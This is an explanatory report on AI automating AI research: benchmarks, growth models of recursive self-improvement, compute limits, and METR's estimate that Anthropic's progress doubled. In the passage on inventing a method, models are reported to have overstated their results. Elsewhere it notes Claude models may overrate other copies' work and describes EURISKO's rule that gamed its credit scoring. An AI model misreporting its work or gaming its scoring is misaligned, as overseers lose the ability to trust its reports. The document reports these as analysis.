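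Every TasteVal task has a reliable score that takes about ten minutes to compute. Real research often has no such score. To see how much the score helped, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the much weaker Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. If the drop is real and the doubling time is the same without a score, losing the score sets AI back by only three or four months.

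Good researchers can often guess how an experiment will turn out, which saves them from running it. Models are getting better at this, but slowly. When given earlier results from the same project, the best models predict with an accuracy about halfway between that of repeating the last score and the limit set by random noise. On the current trend, they will cover 90% of that distance around October 2030.

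Developers could train models directly on projects like these. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 650 rounds of 8,192 answers each. The same number of 40-hour research projects would take 213 million chip-hours, or about $530 million at $2.50 an hour, which the largest companies could afford. Time is a bigger problem, because 650 rounds of 40 hours would take three years even if all the projects in a round ran at once. Developers would have to use much shorter projects or far fewer rounds, and models would learn less from shorter projects about research that takes weeks.

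### Inventing a method and judging an idea

In TasteVal, people have already chosen a problem on which progress is possible and written a fair test for it. AI does much worse when it has to do more of this itself.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method as good as SDPO, which people had recently published. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement that SDPO gives and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results when they wrote them up. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about SDPO, so their results are weak evidence of whether models can invent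 such a method.

This comparison covers a single problem, and it is harsher on AI than it looks because Epoch AI chose SDPO after it had succeeded. Many human researchers who started on the same problem with the same budget would also have found something worse, or nothing. We would need to know how those researchers did to say how far AI is behind a typical one.

The false write-ups are more worrying than the low scores. A weak result does little harm if the AI reports it honestly, because a person can discard it and try again. If the AI exaggerates, someone has to check every result, which is the most laborious part of this work.

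Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an agent can complete every technical step of a project without producing research that an expert would accept.

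A test called TASTE, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), involves no engineering. Models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, and their choices are compared with those of experts. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would average 50%, and would do as well as that model about 4% of the time. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

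It is odd that those newer models did worse here, since they are far better at almost everything else. Jaffe and Sherburn note that TASTE measures agreement with experts' preferences and doesn't follow up which proposals turn out to work. The models could be right where they disagree with the experts, though there is no particular reason to think so. With 92 pairs, part of the apparent decline may be luck. But scores on the test fairly clearly haven't risen steeply, as mathematics scores did between 2021 and 2024.

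Results are similar on other open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) suggests why people inside AI companies may expect more than these results support. Top researchers see models getting much better at engineering, which takes up much of their day, and conclude that AI will soon be better at their whole job. Lambert agrees that models will be superhuman at programming large groups of chips within a few years. He expects this to make experiments much easier and good ideas more valuable, but not to make the models very different in kind.

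### Which parts have made a start

In 2023 language models were bad at mathematics, but they got some problems right, and a computer could check which ones. That was enough for reinforcement learning to work. AI is already well past this point in coding, debugging and monitoring, and in choosing experiments when someone else has set the problem and how results are scored.

Of the parts of AI research, inventing training methods looks most like mathematics did in 2023. Models get only a small part of the way to a good human result, and anyone with enough chips can test whether a new method works. If the comparison holds, models could go from poor to superhuman at this in a few years. It will probably take longer than it did in mathematics, because testing a training method takes longer than the seconds a proof checker needs, and a method that works in a small test may not work at a million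 times the scale.

AI hasn't shown a similar start at judging which ideas deserve the effort. A model that guesses between two proposals will have some early successes, since it is right half the time, but nobody can easily tell it which guesses were right. Developers could train models to copy experts' choices, but imitation would bring them only to about the experts' level. How well a model chooses problems is even harder to assess, and none of these tests measures it.

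This kind of judgement may still come with general ability, as explaining jokes did. OpenAI's researchers gave one hint of this in interviews reported by The Rundown AI. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce important insights about pretraining for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These are recollections from people who work with the agent every day, and they don't show how many bad ideas it also produced or who picked out the good ones.

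## Whether AI that does AI research would keep accelerating

If AI learns to do all of this work, including the judgement, as well as the best people do, a company could have far more researchers than the thousands that leading companies employ now. OpenAI's chips can produce about ten trillion tokens a day, and models use about 500,000 tokens on research work that takes a person a full day. From these figures, Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than current models.

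AI progress would very probably speed up once AI does AI research, but it's less clear that it would keep accelerating. Each improvement would add more AI researchers or make them better, while also leaving fewer easy discoveries to make.

### A model of the loop

Most attempts to weigh these two effects use a formula that the economist Charles Jones developed in the 1990s to explain economic growth. Let $A$ be software efficiency, meaning how much useful AI a company gets from a fixed set of chips, and let $E$ be research effort. The growth rate of $A$ is

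$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,E^{a}A^{-b}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and the exponent $a$ describes how much extra effort helps. If $a$ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If they partly duplicate each other's work, $a$ is below 1. The exponent $b$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $b$ is 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate unless effort rises.

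While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so $E$ rises in proportion to $A$. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{a-b}$, so it rises over time if the returns to research effort, $r = a/b$, are above 1 and falls if they are below 1.

Suppose $b$ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. At $r = 1.5$, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. At $r = 0.8$, it takes 1.15 times as long:

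| Returns to research effort | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 14 months | 21 months | 42 months | 20 years |

The value of $r$ determines whether progress speeds up, but how sharply it does so depends on the difference between $a$ and $b$. With $a = 0.75$ and $b = 0.5$, $r$ is still 1.5, but ten doublings take 5.2 years instead of 3.3.

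An $r$ below 1 also doesn't rule out large, rapid gains, because automation itself greatly speeds up research before the slowdown begins. Suppose $r$ is 0.8, as in the last row, and automation suddenly multiplies research effort by ten. Progress becomes about six times as fast, then gradually slows. By the time it returns to its old pace, efficiency has risen 10,000-fold. This takes under six years, compared with more than 13 at the old pace.

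### Why the formula's infinite end is not a forecast

In the top row of the table, the doubling time shrinks so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that chip speed is limited.

Ord's main contribution is showing how much depends on the generation time, the time one pass through the loop takes. If a microphone stands 30 metres from the speaker it feeds, the howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to cross the gap. In an AI laboratory the steps can last months. Ord proves that if steps have any minimum length, efficiency can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each step adds.

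For example, suppose that each doubling in the top row requires a new model, which takes at least three months to produce. The acceleration then stops at the fifth doubling, nearly three years in. After that, efficiency doubles every three months, a sixteenfold gain each year, compared with twofold at the start. Ord considers a path like this plausible, in which progress speeds up while AI shortens the steps, continues at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally flattens as it approaches a ceiling.

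Nobody knows how far AI software's efficiency can rise. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson works, assumes that it could rise by another six to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation. At the recent growth rate the paper uses, about tenfold a year in effective compute, that would be six to 16 years' worth of progress. So even an explosion that eventually stopped could be very large. But this range is an assumption, and some limits could be lower. Ord lists several, including the limits of neural networks as a method and a lack of data on skills that nobody has written down.

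Some measures could reach infinity without anything strange happening. METR's time horizon would be infinite for an AI that never failed at the kinds of tasks METR uses, but that AI could still be bad at learning new skills or at other kinds of tasks.

### What research on AI has returned so far

The history of AI provides more direct evidence about step two through $r$ than through crossing times. How long AI took to go from beginner to champion at Go is weak evidence about the loop, but researchers can estimate $r$ by comparing how much effort people put into a field with how much more efficient its software became.

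Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated $r$ for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort, along with existing estimates of how fast the algorithms had improved. Their central estimates of $r$ ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% intervals were wide: 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, and 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two fields. The last two intervals include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

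Chan and colleagues averaged the three fields, which gives $a = 1.40$ and $b = 1.01$. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is the recent pace, progress becomes ten times faster after about a year and a half.

That timetable is less certain than the estimates of $r$ behind it. An $a$ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe of any large organisation. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and say the data can't determine $a$ and $b$ separately, though they hope their ratio is more reliable. If both exponents were half as large, $r$ would be the same, but progress would take 2.7 years to become ten times faster.

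The number of papers is a poor measure of research effort. The count for language models leaves out work in other fields that helped them, such as computer vision research, which contributed a lot to the transformer's residual connections. The measure of progress is also weak, because it is a single average growth rate, and Ho and Whitfill had to assume that software improved at a constant pace.

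They also estimated effort from OpenAI's spending on computing and its number of staff between 2022 and 2025. Spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, which they combine into growth in effort of a little over threefold. Algorithms improved about threefold a year. This gives an $r$ just under the threshold of 1.

The true value of $r$ could be lower or higher than these estimates. Davidson's point about methods that mainly help large training runs applies here too. Some of the gains credited to research may have depended on fast growth in computing power, so $r$ would be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, including some of the most important recent ones. They also count a better AI only as a larger number of researchers. Because one brilliant researcher may have an idea that a thousand mediocre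 ones would never have, a gain in quality could be worth more than these estimates reflect.

Chess has much better data, because ratings show how strong programs were every year. In 2024 Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated $r$ at about 0.8 for Stockfish, the leading chess program. Stockfish is only one program in one narrow field, and nobody knows whether research on language models is more like chess or computer vision.

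A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, also reasons from chess and suggests that designing machines may have the same steeply diminishing returns. If intelligence grew at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, a self-improving machine would improve only slightly faster than linearly, and Good's intelligence explosion would not happen.

But a chess rating is already a logarithm. As Ord points out, programs whose ratings rise in a straight line are improving exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is the correct one. The loop depends on how much more research a better AI gets done, which we can't infer from the shape of a rating curve.

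### Chips for experiments

Ho and Whitfill's result reverses when they account for the chips that researchers need for experiments. Their estimates from papers assume that research effort grows at the same rate as the number of AI researchers, but a loop that improves only software doesn't produce any chips.

Computing accounts for about two thirds of research spending, according to an estimate based on OpenAI's 2024 budget. The simplest economic model then gives researchers a weight of one third, so doubling their number without adding chips raises research effort by only 26%. This cuts $r$ to a third, from estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.4 to 0.6, and progress would slow down after automation.

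The limit could be stricter still. In that model, a company can always make up for a lack of chips by adding enough researchers. Another common formula doesn't allow this:

$$E = \left(\tfrac12 L^{\rho} + \tfrac12 K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $L$ is the number of researchers, $K$ is the computing power for experiments, both measured relative to today, and $\rho$ describes how easily one can replace the other. If $\rho$ is negative, the first term shrinks toward zero as $L$ grows, and effort can't rise above a fixed limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that if $\rho$ is −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast.

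With a thirtyfold speedup, a year's progress would take only 12 days. A limit of this kind rules out endless acceleration, but it allows a short burst of very fast progress.

The field's history is also evidence against this simple form of the formula. Computing power has grown by orders of magnitude relative to the number of researchers. If the two were such poor substitutes, one of them should have become a hard limit by now, but neither has.

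That objection is weaker if the scarce input is experiments close to the size of the largest models. A company with a fixed set of chips can run only so many of these, and more efficient software doesn't let it run more if it also uses that software to make its largest models better. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to measure how well researchers can replace chips at AI companies. Their data suggest that researchers can replace chips fairly easily if small experiments are good enough, but hardly at all if experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

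So much depends on whether small experiments predict large results. They can mislead, as with the recipe that won in a small test and lost at full size. But researchers already extrapolate from very small models with some success, and millions of AI researchers might find better ways to do it. Ho and Whitfill would like someone to test this directly, for instance by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover.

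### Work that AI can't speed up

If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Under Amdahl's law, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole job can get. If AI does 90% of the work 100 times faster, the overall speed-up is about nine, and doing that 90% even faster can't raise it above ten. If AI does 99% of the work 100 times faster, the overall speed-up is about 50. Automating the last few tasks that people still do can therefore produce a bigger jump than automating all the others did.

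This law is central to Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 post on Interconnects. He agrees that AI is becoming essential to building AI, but expects enough friction to make progress look more linear than exponential. He argues that a researcher gets a lot more done with three or four agents, and that some people can make use of 30 or 40, but that very few could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day.

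He also doubts that success on narrow targets adds up to a better model. Agents are good at lowering one number, such as a model's loss, but the best researchers get many ideas to work together without making anything else worse. In the training that follows pretraining, he estimates that over 90% of the difficulty is in the last 1 to 3% of performance. When he was a doctoral student, between 2017 and 2022, many people were excited about AutoML, which searched automatically for better network designs and settings, but it never changed his job.

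Much of this is an argument against step one, because an AI that could do all the research could think of the 300 tasks itself and would know how to balance many goals at once. Lambert's more lasting point is that copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, so the ten-thousandth copy adds little. That would mean a low $a$ in the growth model, perhaps lower than for human researchers, who have different educations and interests. A company could reduce the problem by training several different models, but it would have to divide its chips among them.

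He also expects people to keep control of the money. An AI can try out small improvements for less than a million dollars a day, but he thinks it very unlikely that a company would give it billions of dollars' worth of chips without leaders arguing about how to use them. These arguments would slow research even if the AI researchers were perfect, unless competition pushed companies to skip them.

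*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how uneven automation could produce a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one 100 times cheaper cuts the total cost almost in half, but making it cheaper still saves hardly anything more. Progress speeds up for a while and then stalls, even though the AI is still just as good at improving its part.

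Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, using the rest can at most double its speed. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as making trained models run faster. It may help less with new network designs.

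In reply to such worries, Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and others that includes both hardware and software research. In this model, progress can explode even if some tasks resist automation, as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. But there are no data on which tasks will resist automation or for how long.

### Training runs that take months

If each round of self-improvement requires a three-month training run, there can be at most four rounds a year, no matter how quickly the AI does the rest of the research.

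Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* answers that better algorithms also shorten training. If training takes three months and efficiency rises tenfold, a company can train a model as good as its current one in nine days, or spend the same three months training a much better one. It can't get the full benefit of both, and so far companies have mostly preferred better models. An automated laboratory might choose differently, because training several modestly better models in quick succession could produce more progress than one long training run.

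Reinforcement learning, better tools and better instructions can also improve an existing model without a new pretraining run. Ord expects the fastest of these improvement loops to run out of gains soon if nothing else changes, because each affects only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Long training runs therefore limit the pace of progress, but the limit is probably high. Four large improvements a year, with many small ones in between, would be much faster than the industry has ever moved.

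### How strong the loop is now

All of this concerns a laboratory that AI runs by itself. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop could sustain itself today, with people still doing much of the work and no growth in staff or chips. They measure capability with Epoch AI's combined index of test scores, on which doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. In the past, doubling efficiency has required roughly doubling research effort. To sustain the loop, 4.5 extra points of capability must therefore double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

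Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, the score rose by 16 points. At the start, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain is only about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make research more than nine times as productive.

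By this estimate, the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be. Naam uses the same model and reaches a much more pessimistic figure, that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger. Since the model is the same, the difference probably comes from the numbers that go into it, and small changes to these make a big difference:

| Assumption | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
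|---|---|
| AI makes research 1.4 times as productive | 7 times |
| AI makes research twice as productive | 3.5 times |
| AI makes research four times as productive | 1.7 times |
| AI makes research four times as productive, and algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold | About strong enough already |

The first two rows use the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, and the first row falls within Naam's range. The last row uses the estimate of algorithmic progress by Ho, Denain and colleagues. Every row relies on people's own reports of how much AI helps them, which people are bad at judging. So the loop could be far too weak to keep accelerating or almost strong enough, and we can't tell which from current data.

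A loop below the threshold still multiplies the progress from new chips and new staff. In the long run, a loop at just over half the threshold strength makes progress about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without one. With Naam's figures, progress is only 11 to 25% faster. Salvaggio reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

The threshold also concerns AI as it is now, and the loop is probably getting stronger. A better model doesn't help much if people still do most of the work. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Naam's calculation is therefore good evidence that no runaway has started, but weaker evidence about what would happen once AI does all the research.

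Cunningham and colleagues leave money out of this calculation, but it adds another feedback loop. Companies earn more from better AI and spend the earnings on chips and data, which produce better AI. This could keep progress accelerating even if software alone couldn't. It would be slower, because building data centres takes years and requires the cooperation of investors and the people who live nearby. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

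Software progress could also accelerate without much effect on anything else. The loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, and that skill might grow quickly while AI gets better at most other work at an ordinary pace. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. It might not stay narrow, because an AI good at improving algorithms could discover a way to learn other skills from much less data.

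### Programs that worked on their own improvement

People have built self-improving programs for more than forty years, and so far the gains have always run out. Lenat's program EURISKO modified its own rules of thumb. In 1981 it designed a fleet of ships that he used to win a national war-game championship, although he had never played before. He won again the next year under changed rules. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit because he had looked through the program's results every day and removed the bad ideas.

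Some of the bad ideas were ingenious. EURISKO rated its rules by the discoveries they had contributed to, and one new rule did nothing except add its own name to the list of contributors whenever another rule made a valuable discovery. It soon had one of the highest ratings in the system.

EURISKO could change its own rules, but this didn't make it much better at finding more good ones. Lenat came to believe that the program lacked the ordinary knowledge people use to tell promising ideas from silly ones. From 1984 he worked on Cyc, an attempt to write that knowledge down by hand.

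AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, can draw on much more knowledge because it uses Gemini, Google's family of language models. Gemini suggests changes to a program, a computer scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve made an important calculation in Gemini's own training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%.

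This was a case of an AI speeding up its own training. But a company would need about 70 savings of that size to halve the training time, and speeding up the same calculation can't provide them all, because the chips limit how fast it can run. DeepMind's researchers described the gains as moderate and said that each cycle of improvement took months.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, built in 2025 by researchers at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, comes closest to the old idea of a program that edits its own files. It is a coding agent made up of a language model and the software that gives the model tools and instructions. In each round, an agent looks at tasks it has failed and rewrites its own software, then the system tests the new version. The system keeps earlier agents, even weak ones, because these sometimes lead to strong ones later.

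After 80 rounds, the system's score on a set of real software faults had risen from 20% to 50%. It had improved its file-editing tools and started making several attempts and choosing the best. But its underlying language model never changed, and better tools can help only so much when the model isn't capable of fixing a fault. By the end of 2025, the best newer models scored about 80% on similar tasks.

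In all three cases, the program could improve only one part of itself, and the parts it couldn't change limited its progress. Self-play in Go similarly slowed down because people had fixed the size of the network and the learning method. An automated laboratory could change the model, the training method, the data and the tools, so it would have many more ways to improve. The failure of these programs to accelerate is therefore only weak evidence about such a laboratory. They do show that a program can improve itself many times without accelerating, and that greatly improving the part that is easiest to change often helps little.

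### What AI researchers expect

In August 2025, METR published a small survey on how likely the growth of effective compute was to triple in speed by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. His forecast covers only the first step, so someone could accept it and still expect progress to slow down afterwards.

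*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 people, including 11 who worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine from universities. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole projects. One company researcher thought that a model that was really good at coding would already be most of the way along this path.

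Nearly all the researchers interviewed were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as a natural result of automating AI research, but they differed widely on when it would happen and how fast. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. Company researchers see more of what the newest systems can do, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans, and we can't tell from the interviews which of these matters more.

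Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The share among all AI researchers is probably lower. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom didn't take part. They found some participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, and others through a training programme for AI safety researchers. People who think the idea is silly were probably less likely to be invited, and less likely to spend an hour talking about it.

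The interviews also took place before most of the evidence from 2026, and some participants may have changed their minds since. Twenty participants gave a clear answer about what companies would do with AI that could speed up AI research. Half of them expected companies to keep it for their own use, and only a fifth expected companies to release it. One participant from a nonprofit worried that if companies kept it to themselves, outsiders would know less about what was going on.

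## How much AI has sped up AI development so far

A company can hand nearly all of its coding to AI while its models improve only slightly faster than before. Some of the extra code may be unimportant, researchers do much more than write code, and models also improve because companies buy more chips. We therefore need to distinguish how much of the work AI does, how much more each researcher gets done, and how fast the models improve. AI's share of the work has risen enormously, and the pace of improvement has probably about doubled at one company, though people still dispute why.

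### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic publishes the most about its own use of AI. In an October 2026 securities filing, it reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its new code in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. It had reported an eightfold increase for the second quarter.

Anthropic may have counted code differently in the two cases. If it didn't, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, and nothing about Claude improved nearly that fast. The company says even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

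Some of the extra code does jobs that people would have skipped. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

According to METR's *Notes*, a March 2026 study found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of recent AI agents' fixes that passed the automatic tests.

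Once the share of code written by AI gets close to 100%, it can hardly rise any further, even if AI writes better code each month and takes over other parts of the job.

Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If people got as much done as before and Claude's projects were all additional, total output would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times what it was. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with projects that people lead, or smaller, if Claude mostly led minor projects. The 26% is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overrate work by other copies of Claude.

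### How much more each researcher gets done

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the eightfold rise in code to estimate how much coding agents had increased the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and tried several standard economic models. All of them implied that productivity had at least doubled. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

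Eight times as much code could produce only twice as much research. Suppose coding is a third of the work, and research output scales with the amount of code to the power of 1/3 when everything else is held fixed. Eight times the code then multiplies research output by $8^{1/3} = 2$. The gain is smaller if much of the extra code is worth less than the old code.

The other common method is to ask the staff. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as they would with no AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a way to test that number. Would the company be just as happy if it lost all AI assistance but its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking?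 Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was that useful. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, put the true gain at about 1.6 times, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

A trial from early 2025 gives good reason to distrust these self-reports. METR let experienced programmers use AI on some tasks, chosen at random, and not on others. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but METR measured a 19% slowdown, with a plausible range of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

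METR believes programmers had become faster with AI by early 2026, but it couldn't say by how much. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part in its study, and it couldn't reliably time programmers who ran several AI agents at once.

METR (2026) also criticised an earlier survey that Anthropic had used as evidence that its models couldn't automate research. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

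Even a true fourfold gain wouldn't make models improve four times as fast. Suppose half of all progress comes from growth in training compute and half from better methods, and that finding better methods depends equally on researchers' work and on chips for experiments. If AI multiplies the researchers' output by $u$ and the supply of chips grows as before, the pace of progress rises by a factor of

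$$m = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{u}.$$

| Gain in researchers' output | Speed of finding better methods | Pace of model improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Todd's figures are similar. In the spring of 2026, he estimated that a 1.6-fold gain would make progress about 1.2 times as fast, and Anthropic estimated that a fourfold gain would make it less than twice as fast.

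The choice of a square root matters a lot. If chips count for two thirds of research effort, as in the estimate from OpenAI's spending, the square root becomes a cube root, and researchers would have to get 8 times as much done to double the pace.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best direct measurement of the pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Two or three METR staff worked on it full-time from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied data on training, staffing, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models.

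METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the index that Epoch AI uses to combine many test scores into one. It compared the period since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main results:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 times |
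| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic made almost two years of progress in one year, 1.9 times the old pace. Overall, METR judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

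The range across methods is wider than the confidence interval, so the result depends more on the choice of method than on random noise. METR offers two possible reasons for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do, so comparing its models with theirs would understate its progress.

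Including unreleased models also changed the estimate somewhat. It was about 1.7 before METR added the newest ones, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI, perhaps 80%, but stresses that this is a guess. If that figure is right, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace without the extra help from AI. METR also thinks that other causes probably contributed to the initial rise in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't one of them (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and it saw no obvious bottleneck to a further speed-up over the next year.

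Readers can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that material was missing. It warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

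METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic had an incentive to show rapid progress, which appeals to investors, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has doubled the pace of progress, which also gives it a reason to prefer estimates just under a twofold speedup.

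In an August report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speedup above twofold plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

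### Whether AI caused the speed-up

If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have much more than doubled researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, uses a calculation like the one in the table above to estimate that AI made researchers four to nine times as productive. She then raises her estimate to about ten times, because a faster laboratory also uses up the easy discoveries faster, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace.

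Anthropic's staff now say informally that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which Cotra thinks fits her estimate surprisingly well. Her estimate isn't independent evidence that AI caused the speed-up, because she assumes it did and works backwards. The staff's figure doesn't rely on that assumption, but it is probably too high. If they overstate the gain as much as Greenblatt thought they did in the spring, the true figure is about five. By the same formula, that would make progress 1.6 times as fast, or about 1.3 times with the cube root. Even with this lower figure, AI could explain much of the speed-up, but perhaps not all of it.

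The main rival explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training about a year after OpenAI did. nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's change of pace also appears in public test scores that include no internal models.

Progress has sped up before without help from AI agents. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models. Its later analysis found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. Agents in 2024 were too weak to have caused the speedup.

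METR would reply that other causes may have started Anthropic's speed-up but that AI now sustains it. Anthropic removed the reasons for that judgement, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust METR. Anthropic's faster pace has lasted a year, but this doesn't settle the matter because OpenAI's faster pace after 2024 also lasted.

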